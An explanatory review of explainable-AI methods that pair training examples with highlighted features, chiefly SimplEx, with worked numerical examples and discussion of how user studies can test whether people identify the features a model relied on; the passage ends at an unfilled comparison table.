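# Training examples with highlighted features: do they help users judge what a model relied on?

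## The explanation, the question and how it can be tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model made a given prediction. Many current models are neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through layers of arithmetic that people cannot follow by eye. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain each prediction of a trained model. Some use feature highlighting, also called feature attribution or saliency, which marks the parts of the input (pixels, words, patient attributes) that the method scores as important. Others give example-based explanations, which show the user known cases, usually from the training data, that the model treats as similar to the new one. A combined explanation shows examples and highlights features in the examples, in the new case, or in both. Researchers do not yet know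 whether people who see a combined explanation can tell which features the model used.

### One patient, two kinds of explanation

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) provides a convenient example. Crabbé and colleagues trained a small neural network on the records of 35,700 American men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease. The network uses eight features: age, the number of other illnesses, the treatment, the grade and stage of the tumour, the blood level of PSA (a protein that the prostate makes), and two Gleason scores, which are pathologists' ratings of how abnormal the tissue looks. It was right for about 85% of the patients in the test set. Crabbé and colleagues warn that the network is only an illustration and is unfit for medical use, partly because the grades and Gleason scores in their records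 do not always agree.

SimplEx explains a network's prediction as a weighted mix of known cases. In one example, the network predicts that a patient called Joe will die of prostate cancer, and SimplEx relates him to two earlier patients. Bill, who died of his cancer, has 66% of the weight, and Max, who survived, has 34%.

If a doctor is given only feature highlighting, she sees Joe's record with PSA and stage marked. (The marks and all further details of Joe's case are invented here.) She learns that these two entries mattered, but not whether the network treats Joe's PSA as high or low, or whether PSA matters only when the stage is advanced. Crabbé and colleagues make the same complaint about importance scores in general, which don't explain why a model focuses on particular features.

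The gap is wider with images, where a marked region has no name. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as knowing "where" without knowing "what". In its example, a heatmap marks the black eye and red stripe on the head of a Northern Flicker, a North American bird, but doesn't show whether the model relied on the colour or the shape of those parts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

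Without the highlighting, the doctor sees that the network groups Joe with Bill, who died. But Bill may resemble Joe in age, stage, treatment and PSA, and she cannot tell which resemblance counted. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, call this problem prototype ambiguity. They studied a network that classifies birds by matching patches of a photograph to patches of training images. One stored patch shows a white pelican, and a viewer cannot tell whether a new photograph matches it because of the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Another patch comes from a Spotted Catbird. A person would probably look for something green, but the network matched the patch mainly on its dotted texture, and hue was unimportant.

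Combining training examples with highlighted features is meant to provide information that each lacks alone. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) shows how this would work in a good case. A network has labelled a photograph of a zebra "fence". The explanation highlights parts of the photograph's background and links them to similar parts of training images of fences, so a viewer can infer that the network has come to associate blue backgrounds and grass with the label. That would be harder to infer from the highlights or the training images alone.

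For Joe, the corresponding explanation would show Bill's record with, say, the stage marked as the point of resemblance. This leaves the doctor much less to guess, because columns in a medical table have names, unlike patches of an image. Nauta and colleagues point out that methods which highlight image parts may have the same ambiguity as whole examples. The user knows that two patches are similar, but still has to work out in what respect. So even before anyone runs a study, there is less reason to expect success with photographs than with patient records.

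### What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Testing whether users find the right feature requires a definition of "right". Under the usual definition, a model relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change its prediction. To find out whether Joe's prediction depends on his treatment, researchers can replace "hormone therapy" in his record with "radical therapy", leave the other seven entries alone and run the network again. If the predicted risk of death drops from 80% to 45%, the prediction relied on treatment. If the risk stays at 80%, the prediction did not rely on treatment, at least for that change. Nauta and colleagues apply the same logic to pictures by shifting the hue of a photograph so that a blue bird turns purple, then measuring how far the network's similarity score falls.

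Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give model reliance a formal definition for a whole dataset:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) ÷ (expected loss with the feature intact)

Loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. Scrambling a feature means giving each patient another patient's value for it, so the values keep their overall spread but carry no information about the outcome. The model's reliance on the feature is its loss after scrambling divided by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. If a network makes wrong predictions for 15% of patients, and for 30% once PSA is scrambled, its reliance on PSA is 2.

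This ratio concerns average accuracy, whereas an explanation of Joe's case concerns one prediction. If treatment matters for only one patient in a hundred, the ratio will be close to 1 even if Joe is that patient. User studies of individual explanations therefore need the single-case version.

Correlated features cause a further difficulty. Doctors derive the grade of a prostate tumour from its two Gleason scores, so changing the grade in a record but keeping the old scores produces a combination that should not occur, and the network's output for that record may mean little. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional variant of their measure, which captures only the information that a feature adds to the others.

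Correlated features can also mislead an observer about which one a model uses. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. An approximation can match a model's outputs closely while using different features.

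How sensible a feature looks does not show whether the model relied on it. A doctor who sees "stage" highlighted will find it convincing because stage matters in prostate cancer, even if the network ignored it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either one without the other, and the paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) ties plausibility to domain experts in particular, who are the relevant audience in medicine.

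Model reliance is also different from user reliance, which means that a person follows the model's advice. User reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call it overtrust when people often agree with wrong decisions and undertrust when they seldom agree with correct ones.

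### Five outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who study explanations give participants widely different tasks. Five outcomes matter most here, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the researchers score the answers against.

| Outcome | What the user does in Joe's case | What the answer is scored against |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion of the explanation | Rates how helpful or important the explanation is | Nothing outside the user |
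| Perceived correctness | Rates how right the prediction of death seems | Whether the prediction was right, if the study checks |
| Prediction of the model's output | Says what the network will predict for another patient | The network's actual output |
| Detection of the feature used | Names the feature on which the prediction depended | A known fact about the network |
| Quality of the user's own decision | Judges Joe's prognosis with the network's help | What happened to Joe |

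Stated opinions are easy to collect, but Rong and colleagues insist on separating how well people feel they understand a model from how well they do when tested, because the two often differ. A good explanation should raise ratings of perceived correctness when the model is right and lower them when it is wrong. If ratings rise in both cases, the explanation has made people more confident in the model without helping them recognize its errors.

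The survey calls the task of predicting a model's output forward simulation. In what it calls a feature importance query, users identify the feature the model used. In a more detailed version, they predict how changing one feature would change the output. The survey classes the quality of the user's own decisions as human-AI collaboration performance, usually measured as the share of cases a person gets right with the model's help.

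A user can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose that the network relies on treatment and ignores stage, and that in the training data nearly all men with advanced tumours received hormone therapy. A doctor sees Joe beside Bill, notices that both have advanced tumours, and concludes that the network relies on stage. She likes the explanation because it agrees with her medical training. She then predicts the network's output for ten more patients and gets nine right, because stage and treatment nearly always lead to the same prediction. She gets the tenth wrong because he has an advanced tumour but received radical therapy. Her own prognoses are also good, because stage does affect survival. But when asked which feature the network used, she wrongly answers "stage".

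The reverse also happens. A colleague notices that the network relies on treatment and thinks less of the network for that reason, so he rates the explanation poorly. If he knows little about prostate cancer, his own prognoses may not improve.

Only detection of the feature used answers the question directly. Forward simulation comes closest among the others, provided the researchers choose test cases in which the competing features point to different answers, as they do for the tenth patient. Detection is also the hardest to arrange, because the researchers must know what the model relies on before they can mark an answer right or wrong. They can find out by intervening on the model, or they can add a misleading feature, called a planted feature, to the training data and confirm that the model picked it up.

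### Comparisons, chance and the number of participants

If 70% of doctors who see a combined explanation name the right feature, that figure alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because many of them might have guessed the feature from medical knowledge. Testing this requires a control condition, which is a group or task that lacks the component under test and is otherwise the same. Comparison with a control group that sees no explanation measures the value of the whole explanation. To measure what the highlighting adds, the control group must see the same examples without highlights. Random highlights are a stricter control because they also hold constant the presence of coloured marks. Rong and colleagues warn against comparing explanation methods only with one another, because one will always perform best and the study still won't show whether any of them helped.

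In a between-subject design, each participant sees one condition, and researchers compare different groups of people. Slightly more than 55% of the user studies in the survey use this design. In a within-subject design, which about 30% use, each participant sees every condition. Researchers compare each person's results across conditions, so they need fewer participants, which helps when studying doctors and other experts who are hard to recruit. But what participants learn in one condition may affect how they do in the next, so researchers have to vary the order of conditions. The remaining studies mix the two designs.

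Even a fair comparison can give a misleading result by chance. In an invented study with 20 doctors in each group, 14 name the right feature with highlighting and 10 without. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. One way to do this is to shuffle the 40 answers randomly between the two groups many times. About a third of the shuffles produce a gap of four or more in either direction. This proportion, here 0.33, is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With 200 doctors in each group and the same percentages, the p-value would be below 0.0001.

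The 0.05 significance threshold assumes a single test. If a study tests all five outcomes at 0.05 and there is no real effect on any of them, it has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive (if the tests are independent), so careful researchers use a lower threshold for each test.

A confidence interval gives more information than just whether a result is significant. It is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true difference. In the small invented study, the observed gain is 20 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 10 points worse to 50 points better. With 200 doctors in each group, the interval narrows to a gain of between 11 and 29 points.

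Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. If highlighting raises the share of right answers from 50% to 70%, a study with 20 doctors in each group will reach significance only about one time in six. It would need a little over 100 in each group to do so four times in five, the usual target. A small study that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that highlighting is useless, because it would probably have missed a benefit of that size.

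## SimplEx, which explains a prediction as a weighted mix of known cases

SimplEx compares patients by how the network encodes them in an inner layer. It finds the weighted mix of known patients' encodings that comes closest to Joe's, and this gives the weights of Bill and Max in his explanation. It then scores each entry in Bill's and Max's records by its contribution to the match. A doctor sees these scores as highlights, so what she can learn about the network depends on what the scores measure.

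### How SimplEx finds the weights

SimplEx treats a network as an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called a latent representation, followed by a last layer, which turns that list into the output. In the prostate cancer network of Crabbé and colleagues, the eight features fill 26 input columns, since each possible treatment, grade, stage and Gleason score has its own column. The encoder turns these 26 numbers into 50. The last layer multiplies the 50 numbers by fixed coefficients and adds them up to produce two scores, one for each outcome. A standard formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, but SimplEx explains the scores themselves.

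SimplEx needs the network's last layer to be linear, as it often is. If a patient's latent representation is 66% of Bill's plus 34% of Max's, a linear layer gives the patient 66% of Bill's scores plus 34% of Max's. Averaging Bill's and Max's records would not work in the same way, because the encoder is not linear. Probabilities don't mix in these proportions either. Suppose Bill's score for death is 3 points higher than his score for survival, and Max's is 1 point lower. The patient's score for death is then 1.64 points higher than the score for survival, which softmax converts into a risk of 84%. Averaging Bill's risk of 95% and Max's risk of 27% with the same weights would give 72%.

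The user supplies the corpus, which usually comes from the training data but need not. SimplEx encodes every case in it. The corpus hull is the set of points that some mix of these cases can reach:

corpus hull = all points w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, where every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1

Here n is the number of corpus cases, and h₁ to hₙ are their latent representations. The hull of two cases is a line segment, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. For a new case with latent representation h, SimplEx looks for the point ĥ in the hull nearest to h, and it shows the user the weights that produce ĥ. The search starts with equal weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the squared distance between ĥ and h. If the user wants to see only a few cases, an added penalty pushes the smallest weights towards zero.

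The distance that remains when the search ends is the corpus residual:

r = ‖h − ĥ‖

A residual of zero means the mix reproduces the new case's latent representation exactly. A large residual means no mix of the known cases comes close. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the error in the output scores is at most the residual times a constant, the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a vector. The weights don't measure fit, since they add up to 1 however poor the match is. A doctor who sees "66% Bill, 34% Max" without the residual cannot tell whether that mix closely resembles Joe or is merely the best match available in the corpus.

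### From weights to highlighted features

SimplEx scores individual features by measuring changes from a reference input, called a baseline. For images of handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues use a completely black image, which contains no information. Patient records have no equivalent blank, so for the prostate data they use an imaginary patient with the average value of every feature.

SimplEx then moves in a straight line from the average patient to Bill, changing all of the features together in small steps. Each step shifts the latent representation a little, and the derivatives of the encoder divide that shift among the features. Adding up one feature's part over the whole line gives its integrated Jacobian (a Jacobian is a table of derivatives):

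j(c, i) = [x(c, i) − x(0, i)] × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt

In this formula, x(c, i) is the value of feature i in corpus case c, x(0, i) is its value in the baseline, and g is the encoder. The derivative is taken at the point a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the corpus case. Crabbé and colleagues approximate the integral with 200 steps.

The result is a vector with as many numbers as the latent representation. For example, the vector for Bill's stage gives the direction and distance that his stage moves the network's encoding from the average patient's. The vectors for all of Bill's features add up to the whole shift from the average patient's encoding to Bill's.

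A user cannot read 50 numbers per feature, so SimplEx reduces each vector to one. It measures how far the vector points along the line from the baseline's latent representation, h₀, to the new case's. This is the projected Jacobian:

p(c, i) = ⟨h − h₀, j(c, i)⟩ ÷ ⟨h − h₀, h − h₀⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. If the score for Bill's stage is positive, his stage shifts the encoding in the same direction as Joe's overall shift from the baseline. If the score is negative, the shift is in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, the shift is at a right angle to Joe's. The paper's figures show positive scores in blue and negative ones in red.

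Multiplying each score by the weight of its case gives the contribution of that feature of that case. When the mix reproduces the new case exactly, the contributions of all features of all corpus cases add up to 1:

Σ w(c) × p(c, i) = 1

The contributions therefore have a natural scale, but they are not quite percentages, because if one is negative, others can exceed 1.

### An example in two dimensions

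A simple example has two features and an encoder that leaves its input unchanged, so the latent representation is the input. The baseline is (0, 0). The corpus has two cases, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), and the new case is at (0.8, 0.4).

Every mix of A and B lies on the segment between them, where the two coordinates add up to 1. The new case's coordinates add up to 1.2, so it lies just off the segment. The nearest point on the segment is (0.7, 0.3), which gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. The new case differs from this point by 0.1 in each coordinate, so the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

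Since the encoder changes nothing, each integrated Jacobian is the feature's difference from the baseline. Feature 1 of A gives the vector (1, 0), and feature 2 of B gives (0, 1). Feature 2 of A and feature 1 of B equal the baseline and contribute nothing. Crabbé and colleagues assume at this stage that the mix fits well enough to stand in for the new case, so the projection uses (0.7, 0.3). The inner product of this vector with itself is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Feature 1 of A then has a projected Jacobian of 0.7 ÷ 0.58, or 1.21, and multiplying by A's weight of 0.7 gives a contribution of 0.84. Feature 2 of B has a projected Jacobian of 0.3 ÷ 0.58, or 0.52, and multiplying by B's weight of 0.3 gives a contribution of 0.16.

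These two contributions add up to 1. If the projection uses the new case itself, as the published algorithm does, they are 0.70 and 0.15, which add up to only 0.85. The sum is 0.15 short because the mix does not fully reproduce the new case's encoding. When the fit is poor, the highlights therefore leave part of the encoding unexplained.

### Tests of accuracy without users

Crabbé and colleagues first tested how precisely the mixes reproduce what they are meant to explain. They drew a corpus of 100 patients for the prostate network and one of 1,000 images for a second network, which recognises handwritten MNIST digits. Every method could use only a set number of corpus cases for each new case. They repeated the experiment ten times. They measured precision with R², which compares a method's squared errors with those of a dummy method that assigns every case the average. A perfect reconstruction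 scores 1, the dummy scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

SimplEx scored close to 1 on both datasets, for the latent representations and for the output scores. About five corpus cases were enough, and allowing more changed little. The comparison methods averaged the new case's nearest neighbours in the latent space, either weighting them equally or giving closer ones more weight. Their precision peaked at a small number of neighbours, then fell as less relevant cases entered the average. SimplEx avoids this by giving irrelevant cases almost no weight. Its results also varied less between runs, especially on the prostate data. It was again the most precise method for a network that forecasts artificial time series.

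Some of this advantage is built in, because SimplEx searches for the mix with the smallest latent error, and a nearest-neighbour average is one of the mixes it can choose. The result confirms that the search works and that, for these networks, a handful of cases can reproduce the output. A doctor might still not see why the network treats those cases as similar.

Two other comparisons are less informative. The representer theorem expresses a network's output as a sum of contributions from its training examples. With the corpus in place of the full training set, its R² was about −7 on the digits and −66 million on the prostate data. Crabbé and colleagues point out that the theorem requires the full training set and a network whose training has fully settled, and their test did not meet these conditions. They also tried influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a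 training example were missing. Converting the influence scores into mixing weights gave much less precise reconstructions, but influence functions are not designed for reconstruction.

Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether the residual could detect unfamiliar inputs. They mixed 100 digits with 100 handwritten letters, which the digit network had not been trained on, and ranked all 200 images by residual. SimplEx detected the letters about as well as the nearest-neighbour methods. It outperformed them at detecting artificial time series generated by a different process from the training data, and at detecting British patients' data given to a network trained on Americans.

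The pixel-corruption test checks the highlights more directly. For each of 100 new digits, Crabbé and colleagues scored the pixels of 500 corpus images, blackened the highest-scoring ones in every image, and measured how much the residual grew. If those pixels mattered for the match, the damaged corpus should fit the new digit much worse. For comparison, they also chose pixels with Integrated Gradients, a well-known highlighting method that follows the same straight line from a baseline but measures the effect on the network's output. Blackening a few pixels raised the residual more when SimplEx had chosen them. With larger numbers of pixels, the two methods did equally well.

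The test measures damage to the latent match, which is what SimplEx scores and Integrated Gradients does not. It is good evidence that the projected Jacobians find the pixels that matter for the reconstruction. Crabbé and colleagues do not report a test of what the model relied on, which would have changed pixels in the new image and recorded whether the predicted digit changed.

### What the highlights mean

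SimplEx highlights features of the corpus cases and gives no scores to Joe's own features. A doctor who sees "stage" marked in Bill's record may conclude that the network relied on Joe's stage, but the formulas don't support that inference. Joe's record enters the calculation only through its latent representation, so two patients with different records but the same representation would get identical explanations.

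Suppose a network adds up stage and PSA, each measured as a difference from the baseline. Bill has an advanced tumour and baseline PSA, while Joe has high PSA and a baseline stage. If the two differences are equal, the network encodes both men identically. SimplEx then gives Bill all of the weight and marks his stage, but Joe's predicted risk is high because of his PSA. Lowering Joe's PSA would lower the prediction, yet the explanation doesn't mark PSA at all. When Crabbé and colleagues showed the method to clinicians, they presented the scores as the importance of Bill's and Max's features for relating the two men to Joe. This is a narrower claim than that the network relied on the same features of Joe's.

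The second gap is between the latent representation and the output. The last layer of the prostate network reduces 50 numbers to two, so the latent representation can move in at least 48 independent directions without changing either score. The digit network reduces 50 numbers to ten, which leaves at least 40 such directions. A feature that moves the latent representation along one of these directions can be strongly highlighted even though it has no effect on the prediction.

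The two-dimensional example shows this if its last layer outputs the second coordinate and ignores the first. The output for the new case is then 0.4, and changing feature 1 has no effect on it. SimplEx still assigns 0.84 of the explanation to feature 1, because it computes the weights and highlights without using the last layer. A user who followed the highlights would wrongly conclude that the model relied mainly on feature 1.

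Real networks are probably less extreme, since training encourages the encoder to carry information that the last layer can use. Even so, Crabbé and colleagues found that the output was easier to reconstruct than the latent representation in most cases. This is consistent with some latent errors lying in directions that barely affect the output.

The repair would be simple, because Crabbé and colleagues show that passing an integrated Jacobian through the last layer yields the Integrated Gradients score for the same feature of the same corpus case. In the example, that score is 0 for feature 1 of A and 1 for feature 2 of B, so it identifies the feature the output uses. They prefer the latent version because they doubt that a single output can capture a model's complexity, and their stated aim is to understand the latent space. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from telling a doctor what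 the prediction depended on. Even the repaired scores would cover only Bill's and Max's features, not Joe's.

The highlights also depend on the scale of the latent numbers, which the predictions do not determine. Suppose the encoder in the example doubles its second number and the last layer halves it again. The changed network makes the same prediction as the original on every possible input, so it relies on the same features to the same degree. But A now lies at (1, 0), B at (0, 2) and the new case at (0.8, 0.8), so distances along the second coordinate count for more. The nearest mix gives A a weight of 0.64 and B a weight of 0.36. The contribution of feature 2 of B rises from 0.16 to 0.56, ahead of feature 1 of A at 0.44, so SimplEx ranks the features in the opposite order.

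SimplEx does have a weaker kind of stability. *Interpretability of Neural Networks Latent Representations*, a 2024 Cambridge doctoral thesis, reports that SimplEx's explanations do not change under transformations that preserve the geometry of the latent space, such as rotations. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) counts this as an advantage of methods that score examples by their latent representations alone, and argues that rival methods lack it. The guarantee does not cover doubling one coordinate, because that changes distances and angles. The thesis ends by urging a "sane skepticism" towards interpretability methods, many of which failed its robustness tests.

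The baseline is another choice that changes the highlights without changing the model. Crabbé's public code for the method, *SimplEx*, lets the user choose the baseline and sets it to zero in a demonstration with digits. For patients, Crabbé and colleagues use the training-set average and mention the corpus average as an alternative. In the two-dimensional example, the corpus average is (0.5, 0.5). Using it as the baseline leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 but produces quite different highlights. The table shows this change and the effect of doubling the second latent number.

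| Version of the example | Feature 1 of A | Feature 2 of A | Feature 1 of B | Feature 2 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Baseline (0, 0), second latent number doubled | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

With a baseline of zero, A's value of 0 for feature 2 counts as an absence of information and gets no highlight. Against the average, the same value is unusually low and scores as highly as A's value for feature 1. Both results are correct for their baselines, but a user can't interpret the highlights without knowing which baseline the method used. The average patient is also a strange reference point. Each treatment has its own input column, so the average record includes a fraction of every therapy, and the line from it to Bill's record passes through records that no real patient could have.

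Finally, the weights may not be unique. If a third case, C, at (0.5, 0.5) is added to the corpus of A and B, the point (0.7, 0.3) is still 70% A and 30% B, but it is also 40% A and 60% C. Both mixes have the same residual, and nothing in the method makes one more correct than the other. A user shown only the second mix would not know to compare the new case with B. In this example, feature 1 would keep a total contribution of 0.84, split between A and C, because the encoder leaves its input unchanged. With an ordinary encoder, the feature totals could change too.

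Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no case in the corpus is redundant, meaning that no case's latent representation is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1. With 50 latent numbers, a corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most 51 cases, and their own tests used corpora of 100 to 1,000. With a larger corpus, a case being explained can still have a single best mix, especially if it lies outside the hull, where its nearest point is on the hull's surface. The search always starts from equal weights, so repeating it on the same corpus gives the same answer even if another mix would fit equally well.

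## Other methods that link highlighted parts to training examples

Other methods also highlight parts of training examples, but they differ in where the highlights appear and how closely they follow the prediction. SimplEx does not highlight the new case and ignores the network's last layer. Kenny and colleagues also object that it struggles computationally beyond simple datasets such as MNIST.

### Part-prototype networks

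Part-prototype networks, such as the bird classifier that Nauta and colleagues studied, match parts of an image to stored parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. Rudin, a co-author, argues against explaining black-box models after training, and in ProtoPNet the comparisons that the user sees are the ones that produced the prediction.

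ProtoPNet takes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, turns it into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that encodes one part of the photograph. ProtoPNet also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length, ten for each class. For the 200 bird species in the main test, that makes 2,000 prototypes. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

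similarity = log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. ProtoPNet keeps only the score of the best-matching cell for each prototype. The total for each species is a weighted sum of these scores.

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype of that species matches best on the bird's head, with a score of 6.499. Another matches best on the wing, with a score of 4.392. If ε is 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The wing's squared distance is almost nine times the head's, but its score is only about a third lower.

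Training has three stages. ProtoPNet first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, so that each training image has a cell close to some prototype of its own class and no cells close to prototypes of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class. Each prototype now encodes a patch of a real photograph, so it can be displayed. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this replacement leaves a correct and confident prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little. The last stage adjusts the weights in the sum, pushing towards zero those that link a prototype to other classes.

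ProtoPNet shows the user each stored patch beside the new photograph, along with the similarity score and its weight. It draws a box around the matching part of the photograph by stretching the 7 × 7 map of scores to the photograph's size and enclosing the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

Chen and colleagues compared six ProtoPNets with the same networks without prototypes. The ProtoPNets' accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher. Their successors are more accurate. *ProtoSolo* (2025) lists 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 83.6% for a later network that also uses ten prototypes per class. Another network it lists needs 400 prototypes to explain one class, far more than a user could inspect.

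The class total is a weighted sum, so a user can see exactly how much the head prototype added to it. This shows which comparisons the prediction relied on. But the similarity score does not resolve the prototype ambiguity that Nauta and colleagues described.

### Matching regions after training

Twin systems can explain a network already trained without prototypes, which ProtoPNet cannot do. They pair the network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data. The network makes the prediction, and the search finds a training case to explain it. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) point out in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that most example-based methods search by activations, the numbers in the latent representation. Their twin systems search by contributions, which are the activations multiplied by their weights for the predicted class.

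Suppose a network has two latent numbers, with weights of 2 and 0 for the predicted class. The new case is at (1, 5), training case A at (1, 0) and training case B at (3, 5). SimplEx compares activations without these weights, and by that measure B is nearer, at a distance of 2 against 5 for A. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (2, 0) for the new case, (2, 0) for A and (6, 0) for B, so A matches exactly. A is the better explanation because the second latent number has no effect on the output.

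In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) found that their contribution-based method performed best among several ways of weighting features, but their evidence for images was only qualitative. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) adds feature activation maps as highlights. The maps show where the latent feature that contributed most to the prediction is active in the new image and in its nearest training images. Each map shows only one feature, and the method works only with certain architectures.

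Kenny and colleagues designed two algorithms to remove these limits. Their latent algorithm works on the grid of cells in a convolutional network:

1. A highlighting method scores every cell of the new image, and the algorithm selects the most salient cell, ω.
2. The algorithm retrieves the 50 nearest training images and scores their cells in the same way.
3. Among the cells that are important enough in their own image, it selects the one closest to ω.

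Written as a formula, the last step is:

match = the cell (n, i, j) with the smallest ‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖, subject to M(n, i, j) > max(M(n)) ÷ α

Here C(n, i, j) is the list of numbers in row i and column j of neighbour n's grid, and M(n, i, j) is that cell's importance score. The threshold α sets how high the score must be. With α = 5, which Kenny and colleagues recommend, it must be more than a fifth of the highest score in the image. If the highest score is 10, a cell that scores 1 is excluded however close it is to ω. The user sees one box in the new image and one in the training image. Repeating the search for other salient cells gives more pairs. In one example, the network labelled a leopard "cheetah", and three pairs of boxes link the leopard's spots and body parts to similar ones in training images of cheetahs.

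The threshold ensures that the matched cell mattered for its own image's classification. But the distance in the formula is unweighted, so numbers that don't affect the last layer's output can still determine which cell is closest. Contributions may guide the choice of the 50 neighbours, but not of the region within them.

The superpixel algorithm also works for networks without such a grid, provided the last layer is linear. It divides images into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It finds the most salient patch of the new image with LIME, a highlighting method that hides parts of an image and measures the effect on the output. In the neighbours, it scores each patch by hiding everything else and recording the network's output for the predicted class. It then enlarges each patch to full image size, encodes it and, among those that meet an importance threshold,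 β, selects the one closest to the new image's salient patch. With ten neighbours on an ordinary processor, this takes about 60 seconds, compared with 2 for the latent algorithm. Enlarged patches are also unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so their encodings may be unreliable.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports that non-experts have difficulty with twin systems in unfamiliar domains. It proposes choosing neighbours that are more typical of their class and easier for these users to interpret.

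### Influential training texts

Text poses a different problem, because a training example may be several paragraphs long. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes training-feature attribution, which finds the training texts that influenced a prediction and highlights the words that made them influential.

An influence score estimates how much the prediction for a new text would change if a training text had counted for more during training. One version of the method takes the derivative of this score with respect to each word of the training text, so a word scores highly if a small change in its encoding would greatly change the text's influence. Other versions retrieve training texts by their latent similarity to the new one, or score the words with ordinary highlighting methods. The user sees the training texts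 with words marked, or a list of the most often marked words.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects toxic tweets and has wrongly learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity. For the new tweet "yo! that's sick", the method might retrieve the training tweet "shut up!" and highlight its exclamation mark. Without the highlight, a user would probably think the model had relied on the training tweet's words.

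Unlike ordinary highlighting, the method can reveal a pattern that the new text does not contain. For the same reason, this particular prediction may not have depended on a highlighted word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore recommend a final check, changing the suspected feature in new texts and observing the output.

### One inner concept at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, produces a separate heatmap for each of several inner features. It extends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which starts with the network's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each unit j passes its relevance to the units that feed it in proportion to their inputs:

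R(i ← j) = [z(i, j) ÷ z(j)] × R(j)

Here z(i, j) is what unit i contributed to unit j, and z(j) is the sum of all such contributions. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Concept Relevance Propagation does the same, but in a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance that flows through one channel (the output of one filter). The resulting heatmap shows where that channel's contribution came from.

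The user still needs to know what the channel detects. Relevance Maximization ranks the images in a dataset by how much relevance the channel had for a given class. It shows the top-ranked images as references, masking everything except the parts relevant to that channel.

The older practice shows the images that activate a channel most strongly, but a channel can activate strongly without supporting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all respond to buttons. For a picture of a laptop, a channel for keyboard layouts supported the prediction "laptop", while channels for round buttons were active but counted against it.

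A single heatmap of the Northern Flicker did not show whether the model relied on colour or shape. The method separates channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", based on their own subjective reading of the reference images. The dotted texture of the bird's body contributed most. Users must also guess what a channel represents, but they are less likely to guess wrong from several masked images that share one visible property than from a single patch.

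The table compares these methods with SimplEx.

| Method | Where the highlights lie | What selects the examples | What model it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
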